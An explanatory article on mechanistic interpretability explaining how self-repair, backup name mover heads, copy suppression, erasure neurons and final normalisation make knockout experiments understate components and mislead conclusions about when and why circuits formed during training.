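# Self-repair and backup components: how they distort what knockouts say about a circuit's formation

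## What a knockout measures and what is inferred from it about training

In a knockout, or ablation, researchers run a trained neural network on some input, overwrite the output of one part so that it no longer carries that part's information, and measure how much the final prediction changes. Mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer language models into understandable algorithms, relies on knockouts to find circuits, which are sets of components that together carry out a given behaviour. If the prediction gets much worse, the part mattered, but a small change is harder to interpret because later parts of a language model often behave differently when an earlier one is knocked out, which offsets some of the loss. Researchers call this self-repair.

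Some researchers also use knockouts to draw conclusions about training, such as when a circuit formed, which part formed first, or why the model developed backup components. Any error in the knockout measurement carries over into these conclusions, which also depend on further assumptions.

### Inside a transformer

Nearly all large language models are transformers. Text enters as tokens (words or pieces of words), and the model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the processing that follows as a running sum, called the residual stream. An attention layer computes a result from the vectors and adds it to the sum. An MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer then does the same, working on each token position separately, and this pattern repeats through the model. Anything that adds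 its output to the residual stream counts as a component.

Each attention layer consists of several heads that work in parallel and add their outputs independently, so a single head is also a component. A head gives each earlier token an attention weight and copies information from the heavily weighted tokens to its own position. Whatever a component writes stays in the residual stream unless a later component writes the negative of it. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some heads and MLP neurons do this, and compared it to memory management.

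After the last layer the model normalises the residual stream, dividing it by a measure of its size, and converts it into one score for every token in its vocabulary. These scores are the logits, and a function called softmax turns them into probabilities. Write r for the final residual stream at the last position and C₁ to Cₙ for the component outputs that make it up. For a given input, and with the normalisation step approximated as linear, Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, wrote the logit of the right token as a sum over components:

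logit = w · r + b = w · C₁ + w · C₂ + … + w · Cₙ + b

Here w is the direction in the residual stream that raises the right token's score, and b is a constant. Each term w · Cᵢ is one component's direct effect, the amount its own output adds to that score.

### The indirect object task

Much of what researchers know about self-repair goes back to one small model and one kind of sentence. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied GPT-2 small, an early language model with 12 layers of 12 heads, on prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right next word is "Mary", the indirect object, so the task is called indirect object identification (IOI). The paper scored the model by its logit difference, the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". The average over 100,000 examples was 3.56, and a difference of that size makes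 "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John".

The circuit Wang and colleagues found contains 26 heads. It finds the names, discards the one that occurs twice, and outputs the one that remains. At the second "John", several heads detect that the name has already appeared. Four S-inhibition heads (S for subject) carry this information to the end of the sentence, where it makes three name mover heads attend less to "John". The name movers attend to "Mary" instead and copy that name into the output. These heads copy names in general. When the researchers simulated a name mover attending fully to a given name, that name was among the top five predictions more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

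Two further heads, the negative name movers, attend to names in the same way but lower their scores. It is unclear why a model would have such heads, though Wang and colleagues speculated that they hedge the prediction to limit the penalty for a confident mistake. The researchers found another eight heads, the backup name movers, only when they knocked out all three name movers at once to check that they hadn't missed any. The logit difference fell by just 5%, and other heads were now writing the name.

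### Three ways to remove a component

A knockout has to put something in place of the missing output. Write Z(u) for the component's output on input u, and z̃ for the replacement. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, listed four options. Apart from noise ablation, which uses the component's output on the same input with random noise added, they are:

- Zero ablation: z̃ = 0
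- Mean ablation: z̃ = the average of Z(u) over a set of inputs
- Resample ablation: z̃ = Z(u′), where u′ is another input

Zero ablation makes a name mover write nothing on the Mary sentence. Mean ablation makes it write a blend of many names, which no longer singles out Mary but still carries the information that the head outputs a name. Resample ablation might make it write "Alice", from another sentence.

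The choice of replacement value can change a knockout's result. Zero is an arbitrary value, and later components may depend on a head's average output as a sort of constant offset. Wang and colleagues found zero ablation noisy and used means instead. They took those means over sentences with the same grammar but three unrelated names, because averaging over ordinary IOI sentences would have preserved the information that one name appears twice, which the task depends on. McGrath and colleagues considered resample ablation probably the most principled option, since it inserts only values that the model produces. A single substitute gives a noisy result, so they averaged the results of patches from 15 other prompts. Mean ablation instead averages the activations first and then runs the model once.

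All three have side effects. Rushing and Nanda pointed out that an ablated model may be in an internal state that no real input could produce and that training did not prepare it to handle. A report of "no effect" therefore applies only to the replacement and inputs used.

### Direct and total effect

What a knockout measures is the total effect: the change in the answer's score when everything downstream is free to respond. The direct effect is the change with every other component held at the value it had in the intact run. In the notation of causal inference, where do(Z = z̃) means forcing Z to take the value z̃,

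total effect = Y(u | do(Z = z̃)) − Y(u)

direct effect = Y(u | do(Z = z̃, M = m(u))) − Y(u)

Y is the score of the answer on input u, M is all the other components, and m(u) is their intact values. If the normalisation is also held fixed, the second line reduces to w · z̃ − w · z, where z is the component's normal output. If the replacement z̃ adds nothing to the right answer's score, this is the negative of the direct effect from the earlier sum.

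The two numbers differ in the IOI circuit simply because its heads affect the output by different routes. Name movers sit at the end of the chain and write straight to the output, so their direct effect is large. The S-inhibition heads affect the output by changing where the name movers attend. When Wang and colleagues gave the four S-inhibition heads the outputs they would produce on sentences with the two names' roles reversed, the logit difference went from 3.55 to −3.16. The model now preferred "John", even though the name movers themselves had not been edited.

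That example suggests that a knockout should, if anything, do more damage than the direct effect predicts, because it also removes an input that later components use. McGrath and colleagues expected this when they tested Chinchilla 7B, a seven-billion-parameter language model, on factual prompts. For most prompts and layers, however, the knockout did less damage than the direct effect predicted. This was partly because a later attention layer contributed more when an earlier one was knocked out, which they named the Hydra effect.

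### How a removed component can leave the output unchanged

McGrath and colleagues boiled the problem down to a toy model. There is one input, u. One component copies it, so that x = u, and the output is

y = x + f(x, u)

where f stands for whatever happens downstream of x. Now knock out x by setting it to 0. One way for y to stay the same is erasure, f(x, u) = −x, where the downstream part cancels whatever x writes. The other is a backup that acts only when x is missing: f(x, u) = 0 if x = u, and f(x, u) = u otherwise. With u = 3 the arithmetic runs as follows.

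| Case | x | f(x, u) | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure, intact | 3 | −3 | 0 |
| Erasure, x knocked out | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Backup, intact | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Backup, x knocked out | 0 | 3 | 3 |

In both cases, the knockout has a total effect of zero and a direct effect of −3. With f frozen at its intact value, y goes from 0 to −3 under erasure and from 3 to 0 with a backup. A researcher who measures both effects therefore can't tell the cases apart without looking at f, even though x has no net influence on the output under erasure and supplies the intact model's entire output when there is a backup.

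Rushing and Nanda count both as self-repair, and in real models both are usually partial. In their example, an early component adds some amount to a logit and a later one responds by removing 70% of it, so knocking out the early component lowers the logit by only the remaining 30%. Both occur in the IOI circuit. Knocking out the name movers makes the negative name movers subtract less and the backup name movers add more. *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes these two responses to qualitatively different mechanisms.

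All of this happens within a single forward pass, with the weights frozen, and restoring x returns the network to exactly its original state. Recovery through further training is a different process, though people describe it in similar words. *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts* (2024) describes experiments in which a model was pruned of some neurons and then retrained. In a control condition with randomly chosen neurons, pruning left the model with an F1 score (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1) of 0.219 at picking out named entities in text. Two epochs of retraining raised the score to 0.330, and longer retraining took it slightly above that of the unpruned model. This recovery came from new weight updates, so it shows what training can rebuild after damage but gives no reason to think that the original model already had a backup component.

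### Four inferences about training

A knockout result applies to one set of weights and one set of inputs. Naomi Saphra, who studies how language models develop during training, complained in *Interpretability Creationism* (The Gradient, 2023) that researchers tend to explain the features of finished models with plausible stories without checking how those features developed. Researchers can easily draw four such stories from knockout results.

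If removing a head changes nothing, that doesn't establish that the head is a leftover from earlier in training or that it never had anything to do with the task. Both conclusions assume that a component which contributes will show a total effect. The toy backup case is a counterexample for the main component, and Rushing and Nanda acknowledged that it is unclear what the "true effect" of a perfectly repaired head is. The assumption also fails for the backup. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved that a model can contain two components with the same activations, the same gradients and the same null result in a single knockout, one of which takes over when the main components are removed while the other remains irrelevant.

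Knockouts are still a reasonable way to search for the main parts of a circuit. Rushing and Nanda noted that self-repair on ordinary text is usually incomplete and that a few components matter far more than the rest, so an important head should normally still stand out. This helps much less when an argument rests entirely on a null result, and they acknowledged that repair may be complete on the narrow sets of prompts that most circuit studies use.

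A head that really does nothing in the final model may still have mattered earlier in training. In *The Parable of the Prinia's Egg*, Saphra argued that a model may have needed a trait to reach its final solution and then stopped using it, much as webbing evolves for gliding before an animal has wings. Knocking out a head in the final model therefore can't distinguish one that training once relied on from one that was never involved. A large effect can also mislead, because a head that has lost its function may be so entangled with the rest of the network that removing it still does damage.

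The next inference uses checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. A researcher repeats the same knockout at each checkpoint, plots the effect, and takes the step at which the curve rises as the date the circuit formed. This works only if other components compensate for roughly the same share of the removed contribution at every checkpoint. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a head adds 2 logits to the right answer from step 10,000 onwards, and that a backup able to replace 1.5 of them forms at step 20,000. The knockout effect then drops from 2 to 0.5, and the head appears to be fading even though its own contribution has not changed. If the backup had formed first, the main head's curve would never have risen above 0.5, and a researcher using a threshold of 1 logit would have missed the head's formation.

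Knowing when a head took on its role also doesn't establish when the circuit formed. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) followed the IOI circuit through the checkpoints of Pythia, a family of openly released models. Individual heads joined and left the circuit during training, so a separate test was needed to determine whether the underlying algorithm stayed the same.

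Self-repair may be a by-product of training rather than something training rewarded. Wang and colleagues guessed that the backup name movers came from dropout, a training method that randomly zeroes activations and so could reward robustness. This kind of explanation assumes that training selected a structure for what it does under a knockout. But a deployed model never undergoes a knockout, and McGrath and colleagues remarked that protection against one looks like a waste of parameters. Rushing and Nanda traced part of self-repair to the normalisation step, which rescales whatever is left in the residual stream after a head is removed, and which is hard to see as a learned defence. They also saw backup name movers doing ordinary name moving on more general text, so these heads may look like backups mainly because the IOI sentences don't require them.

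Redundancy may also depend on the training data. *Hierarchical Latent Structures in Data Generation Process Unify Mechanistic Phenomena across Scale* (2026) compares models trained on hierarchical data with models trained on flat data. A head-level Hydra effect appeared in the models trained on hierarchical data and stayed near zero in the others. If changing the data is enough to produce redundancy, then finding redundancy does not show that anything in training rewarded the model for surviving damage.

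A researcher who finds that one head matters most in the finished model may also infer that it learned the task first and that the backups came later. This assumes that the heads' roles never changed during training. A head that is now a backup could be the original, displaced by a better one halfway through training, and a knockout in the final model would give the same result either way.

*Copying Before Suppression* (2026) reports that the released Pythia models at first got worse at choosing between the two names in IOI sentences. Within the first 3,000 training steps, accuracy fell well below chance, meaning that the models favoured the wrong name, and it recovered soon afterwards. In the 160-million-parameter model, the general language-modelling loss kept falling during the deterioration, so the usual training curve did not reveal it. The study's causal experiments suggest a temporary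 arrangement of components early in training, which an analysis of the mature circuit can miss. Saphra, interviewed for Quanta Magazine's *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves* (2025), offered a better test of whether a structure is responsible for a function. If it is, one might expect the two to arise together, and a researcher needs checkpoints to see whether they did.

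## Measuring how far a knockout understates a component

To find out how much of a component's contribution a knockout misses, a researcher measures its direct effect in the intact model, knocks it out, and measures the total effect on the same input. If nothing downstream reacted, the logit would fall by exactly the amount the component had been adding. Rushing and Nanda defined self-repair as the gap between this expectation and what actually happens:

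self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE

Δlogit is the correct token's logit after the knockout minus its logit before, and ΔDE is the change in the component's own direct effect. With the resample ablation they used, ΔDE is roughly the negative of the original direct effect.

Suppose, as in their example, that a head has a direct effect of 0.5 and that knocking it out changes the logit by −0.2. The self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. The knockout shows only two fifths of the head's direct effect because the rest of the network makes up the other three fifths.

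Adding the same constant to every logit doesn't change the model's probabilities, but it could be mistaken for self-repair. Rushing and Nanda therefore shifted the logits to average zero before comparing runs. They also computed all direct effects with the normalisation scale of the intact run, so any change in that scale counts towards self-repair.

The formula can give a negative number. If knocking out the head in the example had lowered the right token's logit by 0.8 instead of 0.2, the result would be −0.3, because later components did worse without the head. Rushing and Nanda call this downstream breakage and don't count it as self-repair. Compensation also has a negative sign when the head normally lowers the right token's logit, because knocking out that head should raise the logit. A self-repair figure can therefore be interpreted only alongside the head's direct effect.

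The formula also gives only a net figure. Suppose that when the head is removed, a later head that relied on its output loses 0.3 logits and a backup gains 0.3. The formula gives zero even though a backup responded. This is a serious problem for components such as the S-inhibition heads, which act mainly by influencing other heads. Their direct effect is small, so it is a poor guide to how much damage to expect from removing them. Rushing and Nanda listed the focus on direct effects as a strong limitation of their work.

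### Name movers and their backups

Wang and colleagues discovered backup heads before anyone had written down this formula. Removing the three name movers lowered the logit difference by only 5% (about 0.18), and they then repeated the search that had found the name movers, this time on the damaged model. The search used path patching, which replaces a head's output with its output on another sentence, but only along paths that reach the logits without passing through another head. It therefore finds heads that write directly to the output. The eight backup name movers are the heads with the largest influence in this second search.

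Those eight heads had little in common in the intact model. Four behaved much like name movers, two attended equally to both names and copied both, one favoured the first mention of the repeated name, and one seemed to track the subjects of clauses. "Backup" describes how they respond to this knockout on these sentences, and doesn't establish that they share a function, let alone that they developed in the same way.

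Gong and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment. Their intact model had a logit difference of 2.57, lower than in the original study, and removing the name movers reduced it to 2.29. The direct contribution of the eight backup heads was already 0.57 before the knockout and rose to 1.68 after it.

To check that this rise mattered, Gong and colleagues removed the name movers again while holding the backups at their outputs from the intact run. The logit difference fell by 0.57 more than it had when the backups could respond. This confirms that the backups carried out part of the repair, but the extra drop is only about half of the 1.11 logits they had gained in direct contribution. Presumably other components adjusted once the backups were held fixed. Adding up changes in direct effects shows where the logits came from, which is not quite the same as measuring how much worse the output would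 be without each change.

### Whole layers in Chinchilla

McGrath and colleagues measured compensation throughout Chinchilla 7B, a larger model with 32 layers. They gave it 1,209 unfinished factual statements from the Counterfact dataset, such as one to be completed with the sport that Honus Wagner played. For each prompt, they knocked out one attention or MLP layer at a time, using resample ablation, and tracked the logit of the token with the highest probability in the intact model. They then added up how much the direct effect of each later layer changed after the knockout. This sum, the compensatory effect, covers the self-repair from later attention and MLP layers.

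The response was strongest at the middle layers, where it restored about 70% of the lost logit. If an attention layer there added 2 to the answer's logit, knocking it out would lower that logit by only about 0.6.

The study also reports that at layer 23, compensation explained 92% of the variance in a regression across prompts. This means that the size of the response was highly predictable from how much the layer had been contributing, not that the model recovered 92% of what it lost. The slope of the regression line gives the share restored, and it stayed below one at every layer past layer 13, so those knockouts still did some damage. At layer 23, nearly all of the response came from MLP layers erasing less.

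Neither figure applies to the whole network. Early layers had large total effects but almost no direct effect, since they mostly produce inputs for later layers, so the comparison is of little use for them. The last layers have few layers after them that could respond. In the examples McGrath and colleagues examined, one later attention layer responded by contributing much more, while the other attention layers hardly changed.

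### Single heads on ordinary text

In Chinchilla, direct and total effects were poorly correlated at most layers. Rushing and Nanda suspected that removing an entire layer was too drastic, so they knocked out one head at a time. They also used ordinary text instead of the factual prompts, running Pythia-1B on a million tokens from its training dataset, The Pile. They did the same with other Pythia models, two sizes of GPT-2 and, on smaller samples, Llama-7B.

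Most heads contribute little on most tokens. A head that copies names, for example, does nothing useful in a passage without names, so averaging over all of The Pile would mainly measure noise. Rushing and Nanda therefore ranked the tokens by each head's direct effect and measured self-repair on the top 2%. They found self-repair in many late-layer heads in every model family they tested. It was usually partial, so the knockouts still caused a small but noticeable drop.

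Results for single heads were not much more consistent. For two heads in Pythia-410M, the average across 5,000 tokens indicated self-repair, but the amount varied enormously from token to token. On some tokens it was far smaller than the head's direct effect, and on others it was larger, so removing the head raised the correct token's logit. Another head had substantial direct effects with no clear relation to the knockout results, which suggests that the rest of the model sometimes compensated for it almost completely. Rushing and Nanda concluded that no simple rule, such as 70% repair for every late head, fits the data.

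This variation makes percentages unreliable. Suppose a head adds 0.01 to a token's logit, and knocking the head out raises that logit by 0.2. The self-repair is 0.21, or 2,100% of the direct effect, and a few tokens like this can dominate an average. When Rushing and Nanda estimated the percentage that the final normalisation restored, they used only the top 2% of tokens and capped each token's value between 0 and 100%. Capping removes absurd values, but it also records 150% repair as 100% and hides any breakage. A self-repair percentage is hard to judge without knowing how the researchers selected the tokens, whether they capped the values, and how widely the values spread.

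### Newer models and finer accounting

More recent work suggests that the share restored can vary a great deal with model size. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) returned to the indirect object task with six Pythia models of 410 million to 12 billion parameters, all trained on the same data in the same order. In each model, they zeroed more and more of the heads that retrieve the right name. Removing the same number of heads takes away more from some models than from others, so they compared the models at the point where the removed heads had been contributing 0.5 logits, interpolating between neighbouring knockouts.

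In another experiment, they damaged ten heads in the smallest model without removing them, by rounding their weights to 4-bit numbers with deliberately poor calibration. The table gives the results in logits. The repair is the contribution lost minus the fall in the logit difference.

| Model and damage | Contribution lost | Fall in logit difference | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M, heads zeroed | 0.50 | −0.05 (a slight rise) | 0.55 |
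| Pythia-12B, heads zeroed | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.12 |
| Pythia-410M, ten heads rounded to 4 bits | 1.70 | 0.54 | 1.16 |

These heads added the same amount to the answer in both models, but a researcher with only the knockout results would conclude that they are useless in the small model and important in the large one. The rounding experiment indicates that compensation doesn't require removing a head completely, since the damaged heads were still active.

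Repair was greatest in the smaller Pythia models, which also take little compute to study at many checkpoints, so researchers investigating training are likely to run into the problem. Gupta and colleagues also saw repair decline with size in the OPT family. Still, their evidence concerns a single task, and size can't be the whole explanation. Chinchilla 7B is larger than most of the Pythia models in the comparison, yet it restored about 70% of its losses at middle layers on factual prompts.

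The amount of repair also depends on what the researcher puts in place of the missing output. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, asked versions of Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B whether statements were true or false. They paired each statement with a near-identical one that had the opposite answer. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for more than half of the effect on the verdict. The researchers placed every possible replacement value v for such a neuron on a scale:

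λ = 2(m − v) / Δ

Here m is the midpoint between the neuron's values on the two statements, and Δ is its value on the opposite statement minus its value on the current one. The neuron has its intact value at λ = 1, its value for the opposite statement at λ = −1, and the midpoint value, which favours neither statement, at λ = 0.

Suppose a neuron has the value 4 on the true statement and 2 on the false one. With the true statement as input, m is 3 and Δ is −2. Mean ablation might insert a value near 3, which gives a λ near 0 and removes the information about which statement is true. Zero ablation gives λ = −3, which pushes the model towards "false" three times as hard as the false statement would, rather than deleting the neuron's signal. Resample ablation can give any λ, depending on the statement that supplies the replacement.

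This matters because the downstream response grew with the size of the intervention. Ahmad and colleagues tested 81 downstream units, which were neurons and other directions in the weights. For 68 of them, the contribution to the verdict changed roughly linearly with λ between 1 and −1, then levelled off beyond −1. That proportion may not carry over to other tasks, since it comes from true-or-false questions and from units the researchers picked because their weights pointed to words about truth. On the indirect object task in GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach followed the same roughly linear pattern. Two studies of the same component can therefore report different amounts of repair simply because one used zeros and the other used means, which is a good reason to repeat a knockout with more than one kind of replacement.

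### When the direct effect is too high

So far this section has compared the knockout with the direct effect, but the direct effect can mislead too, because later layers may cancel part of what a component writes even without an intervention. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) used cosine similarity to compare what different layers write to the residual stream over about 100,000 tokens. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. In five of seven open model families, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, neighbouring layers had an average similarity of about −0.2, meaning that each layer undid some of what the previous one had written. GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models did not show this pattern.

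When the researchers changed the strength of a layer's output, the next layer's correction also changed roughly in proportion. In such a model, knocking out a component also removes some of the correction that would have followed it, and the formula counts this as self-repair. Part of the gap between the two effects is therefore due to the direct effect overstating the component's net influence. The toy case of erasure in the previous section is the extreme, where the net influence is zero.

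Patrawala and colleagues measured the overall output of whole layers, so we can't tell from their figures how much of any particular head's push towards an answer is cancelled. But their results make it risky to treat the direct effect as a component's "true" importance and the total effect as a flawed estimate of it.

Researchers usually measure a component's direct effect by multiplying its output by the model's final output weights. Ahmad and colleagues point out that this becomes less reliable the further the component is from the end of the network, and they argue that this is why compensating components have been found almost exclusively in late layers. To avoid the problem, they measured each unit's total effect inside the damaged model.

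### Why a small total effect is ambiguous

Rearranging the formula gives Δlogit = ΔDE + self-repair. A knockout alone measures only Δlogit. If Δlogit is close to zero, both terms on the right may be close to zero, or they may be large and cancel out. Even a precise measurement of Δlogit can't distinguish these cases.

Induction heads show how much a knockout can understate a component. These heads find an earlier occurrence of the current token and attend to the token that followed it, which helps a model continue repeated text. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) took the five heads with the strongest induction pattern in each model, replaced their outputs with averages, and measured how much of the model's advantage on repeated text disappeared. The loss ranged from 3.6% in GPT-2 large to 63.7% in the most affected model. GPT-2 medium had the second-smallest loss, at 4.7%.

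Induction heads are probably relevant to repeated text in GPT-2 large. The paper treats the two larger GPT-2 models as extreme cases of compensation, whereas Rushing and Nanda had the informal impression that induction heads don't undergo self-repair. Other heads may have compensated after the knockout, or they may already have been doing most of the copying before it. Attention patterns can't distinguish these explanations, because they don't measure how much the five heads were writing to the answer.

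Measuring the direct effect as well would help to separate those explanations. But even if both effects are near zero, the component may still matter. It may work entirely through other heads and have a backup that can take over when it is removed. Or it may help on half of the prompts and hurt on the other half, so the effects average to zero. Showing convincingly that a component is unimportant would require small effects both on individual prompts and on average, under several kinds of replacement, and a joint knockout to check for hidden backups. Even then, the conclusion would apply only to the kinds of input tested.

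### Finding a circuit is easier than ranking or dating its parts

McGrath and colleagues came across self-repair while trying to automate circuit discovery by knocking out one component after another. They didn't think the project was hopeless, because compensation is typically below 100% and so leaves some signal. Rushing and Nanda defend circuit discovery for the same reason, and also because a few components matter far more than the rest. If one head contributes 3 logits and another contributes 0.1, then 70% repair of the larger head still leaves a knockout effect of 0.9. Even with no repair of the smaller head, a researcher could easily see which one belongs in the circuit.

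This reply works well if the question is whether a component belongs in the circuit, but ranking the components also requires the network to restore a similar share of each one's effect. Suppose one head contributes 0.5 logits, of which the network restores 60%, and another contributes 0.4, of which it restores 10%. The knockout effects are then 0.2 and 0.36, which puts the heads in the wrong order. Rushing and Nanda found differences between heads that make such reversals plausible, and acknowledged that borderline components could end up on the wrong side of a cut-off.

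These errors may not average out. McGrath and colleagues inferred from their results that more important components are more likely to be robust to ablation. If so, knockouts tend to understate a circuit's most important components the most.

Dating a component also requires the share of its effect restored after a knockout to stay similar over time, and there is evidence that the downstream response changes during training. Patrawala and colleagues examined checkpoints of OLMo 7B, a fully open model. They found no consistent sign of neighbouring layers correcting each other after 5% of training, but by 21% the pattern had appeared in the middle of the network, and it then strengthened and spread. A head with the same output at both checkpoints could therefore be cancelled more, and have a smaller knockout effect, at the later one. Plotting the direct effect next to the total effect at each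 checkpoint would reveal this discrepancy for a head that writes straight to the output, but not for one that works through other heads.

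## Identifying what compensates for the missing component

As the toy model of erasure and backup showed, very different mechanisms can produce the same self-repair figure. To tell them apart, Rushing and Nanda broke the figure down by where the logits came from:

self-repair = ΔDE of later heads + ΔDE of later MLP layers + effect of the final normalisation

A researcher can measure the change in direct effect for every later head and MLP layer, and attribute the remainder to the normalisation. This breakdown shows which parts of the model to examine. To find out what a part was doing, the researcher also needs the sign of its contribution in the intact model and some idea of what it responds to.

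### Backup heads that start doing the missing work

In the IOI circuit, the backup name movers raise the correct name's score more when the name movers are removed. *Copy Suppression* explains this through attention. A head's attention depends on how well a query vector, computed at its own position, matches a key vector from each earlier position. The paper uses GPT-2 small's weights to work out how a name mover's output changes the queries of later heads. A name mover that copies "Mary" makes the backup heads attend less to "Mary", so removing the name movers makes them attend to it more. Because the backup heads copy whatever they attend to, this raises the name's score.

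An experiment in the 2023 preprint of *Copy Suppression* tested whether backup heads hold back because the answer, "Mary", is already in the residual stream. The researchers took the outputs of the name movers and one negative head, deleted the part along the direction that raises the score for "Mary", and passed the result to the queries of later heads. Most backup heads behaved almost as before, so something else in those outputs must be holding them back. The study didn't identify what it is.

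Rushing and Nanda tested the same heads differently. They gave the backup name movers the residual stream that the name movers had read, which amounts to zeroing every head and MLP layer in between. The backup heads began to move names. Rushing and Nanda took this to suggest that both groups respond to the same signal that a name needs copying, and that the name movers, which come earlier, usually remove the signal by copying the name.

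To identify a backup head, a researcher should look for a contribution that is small in the intact model and clearly positive after the knockout, along with a shift in attention that explains the rise. Holding the head at its intact output should also make the knockout more damaging, as it did for Gong and colleagues. Such a head is a standby component in that it can do the missing component's work but mostly doesn't. This doesn't establish that it formed as a standby during training, since these heads also move names on ordinary text and may have formed for that reason.

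### Negative heads that relax

The IOI circuit's two negative name movers lower the score of the correct name. *Copy Suppression* found that this is one case of a more general behaviour called copy suppression, in which earlier components predict a word that is already in the text, and a head attends to that word and lowers its score. The paper focuses on the stronger of the two name movers, L10H7 (head 7 of layer 10, counting from zero). Given "All's fair in love and", earlier components in GPT-2 small predict another "love", because words that have appeared once often appear again. L10H7 attends back to the first "love" and lowers that word's score, which makes "war" more likely.

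The last two steps can be checked in the weights. For 84.7% of the tokens in the vocabulary, attending to a token makes L10H7 put that token among the ten it suppresses most. For 95.7%, a prediction of the token makes the head attend to that token more than to any other. With everything except these two behaviours deleted, the head kept 76.9% of its original effect on the model's predictions on ordinary web text.

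Copy suppression produces self-repair without any special response to damage. If the name movers stop predicting "Mary", there is less for the negative heads to suppress. To see how much this matters, the researchers knocked out the name movers and recorded the contribution of each later component to the logit difference before (x) and after (y). The share of repair from component c is

share of c = (y_c − x_c) / Σ (y_i − x_i)

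where the sum runs over all later components. L10H7 and the other negative head, L11H10, had a combined share of 39%. That is a share of the net change in later components. It doesn't mean that the two heads restored 39% of what the knockout removed.

Negative and backup heads both raise the logit difference after the knockout, but they respond to the name movers in opposite ways. When the name movers predict a name, a negative head attends more to it and lowers its score, while a backup head, which would raise the score, attends less to it. The sign of a head's contribution in the intact model usually shows which kind it is, and its attention pattern provides a check.

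Negative heads can also compensate for each other. If L10H7 is missing, the copied word is still unsuppressed in the residual stream that L11H10 reads, so L11H10 suppresses it more. The preprint of *Copy Suppression* estimates that up to half of L10H7's indirect effect on the model's loss passes through L11H10. Knocking out one negative head therefore understates how much it suppresses, just as knocking out a name mover understates how much it copies.

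As for why training produces such heads, the preprint offers three theories and calls them speculative:

- They may stop the model from being overconfident. Removing L10H7's direct effect was enough to turn GPT-2 small from slightly overconfident to slightly underconfident.
- They may correct the crude copying of earlier heads. In that case they should form at around the same time as copying does, which researchers could check by examining checkpoints.
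- They may offset a quirk of models that use one matrix both to read tokens in and to score them at the end, which makes the current token look like a good guess for the next one. This can't be the full explanation, because copy suppression also occurs in models with separate matrices.

In all three theories, the head is useful in the intact model, so it could form without training rewarding the model for surviving damage. The 39% figure also shouldn't be assumed to hold in other models. The published version of *Copy Suppression* reports that copy suppression heads are weaker in larger models (Llama-2 7B and 13B) and that the mechanism behind the IOI task does not generalise to them.

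### Neurons that stop erasing

MLP layers can compensate much as negative heads do. In the erasure example from Rushing and Nanda, an early component adds x to a logit and a later one responds with −0.7x, which leaves 0.3x. If x = 2, knocking out the early component removes both contributions, so the logit falls by 0.6 instead of 2. The formula gives 1.4 logits of self-repair, even though no component has taken over the early component's function.

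This happens only if the later component is reacting to the early one. If both react to a third component further upstream, knocking out the early component leaves the −1.4 in place, and the logit falls by the full 2. Establishing erasure therefore requires both a negative contribution in the intact model and evidence that it shrinks when the suspected target is removed.

Rushing and Nanda looked for the source of self-repair in individual neurons. They knocked out an attention head just before the last MLP layer of Pythia-160M, took the tokens on which that layer repaired the most, and picked out the neuron that contributed most to the repair on each token. In most cases the neuron had been erasing, meaning that it lowered the correct token's logit, and after the knockout it erased less. The layer as a whole usually raised the logit, so a researcher who measured only whole layers would have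 missed the erasure or mistaken it for a backup.

A few neurons can account for a lot of repair. In Llama-7B, which has 11,008 neurons per MLP layer, the top neuron alone made up for 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. But the repair came from different neurons on different tokens, not from a dedicated set. In the Pythia-160M experiment, no neuron was among the ten strongest repairers on more than 16% of the tokens. Rushing and Nanda suggested that different neurons erase different kinds of prediction.

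Selecting the neurons that repaired the most also exaggerates their role. Rushing and Nanda estimated that about 40% of the neurons in the final layer changed a little after a knockout, with many of the changes cancelling out. The top few neurons can therefore add up to more than the entire layer's net repair. In Llama-7B, only the top neuron had a negative contribution on a typical token, so reduced erasure is probably not the only mechanism in MLP layers.

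Erasure neurons raise the question of why training leads a model to write something and then partly cancel it, even when nothing has been knocked out. The reason might involve calibration or the correction of early guesses. Whatever the reason, the repair that follows a knockout is a side effect.

### The final normalisation

Some self-repair comes from the final LayerNorm rather than from a later head or neuron. Before the model computes its logits, this LayerNorm divides the residual stream by a factor proportional to the stream's length as a vector. A knockout changes that length, which rescales everything else in the stream.

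The effect is easiest to derive for a head with no components after it. Some models, including Pythia, compute attention and MLP layers side by side, so a head in the last layer writes only to the final residual stream. Call that stream r, and let d be the direction that raises the right token's score. Leaving out constants,

logit = (d · r) / S

The knockout changes the head's output by ΔC and the scaling factor from S to S′. The new logit is

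logit′ = (d · r) / S′ + (d · ΔC) / S′

By definition, d · r is S × logit. And because Rushing and Nanda measured direct effects at the intact scale, d · ΔC is S × ΔDE. Substituting both and subtracting the original logit gives their formula:

Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × ΔDE

Subtracting ΔDE leaves the self-repair:

self-repair = (S/S′ − 1) × (logit + ΔDE)

If S′ is smaller than S, the normalisation amplifies whatever is left. Suppose the right token has a logit of 10, the head contributes 0.5 to it, and S/S′ is 1.02. The self-repair is 0.02 × 9.5 = 0.19, so removing the head lowers the logit by 0.31 instead of 0.5. A 2% change in scale offsets more than a third of the head's direct effect because it applies to the entire remaining logit, which is much larger than the head's contribution. With a ratio of 1.06, the self-repair would be 0.57, and removing the head would raise the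 logit even though the head contributes positively to it.

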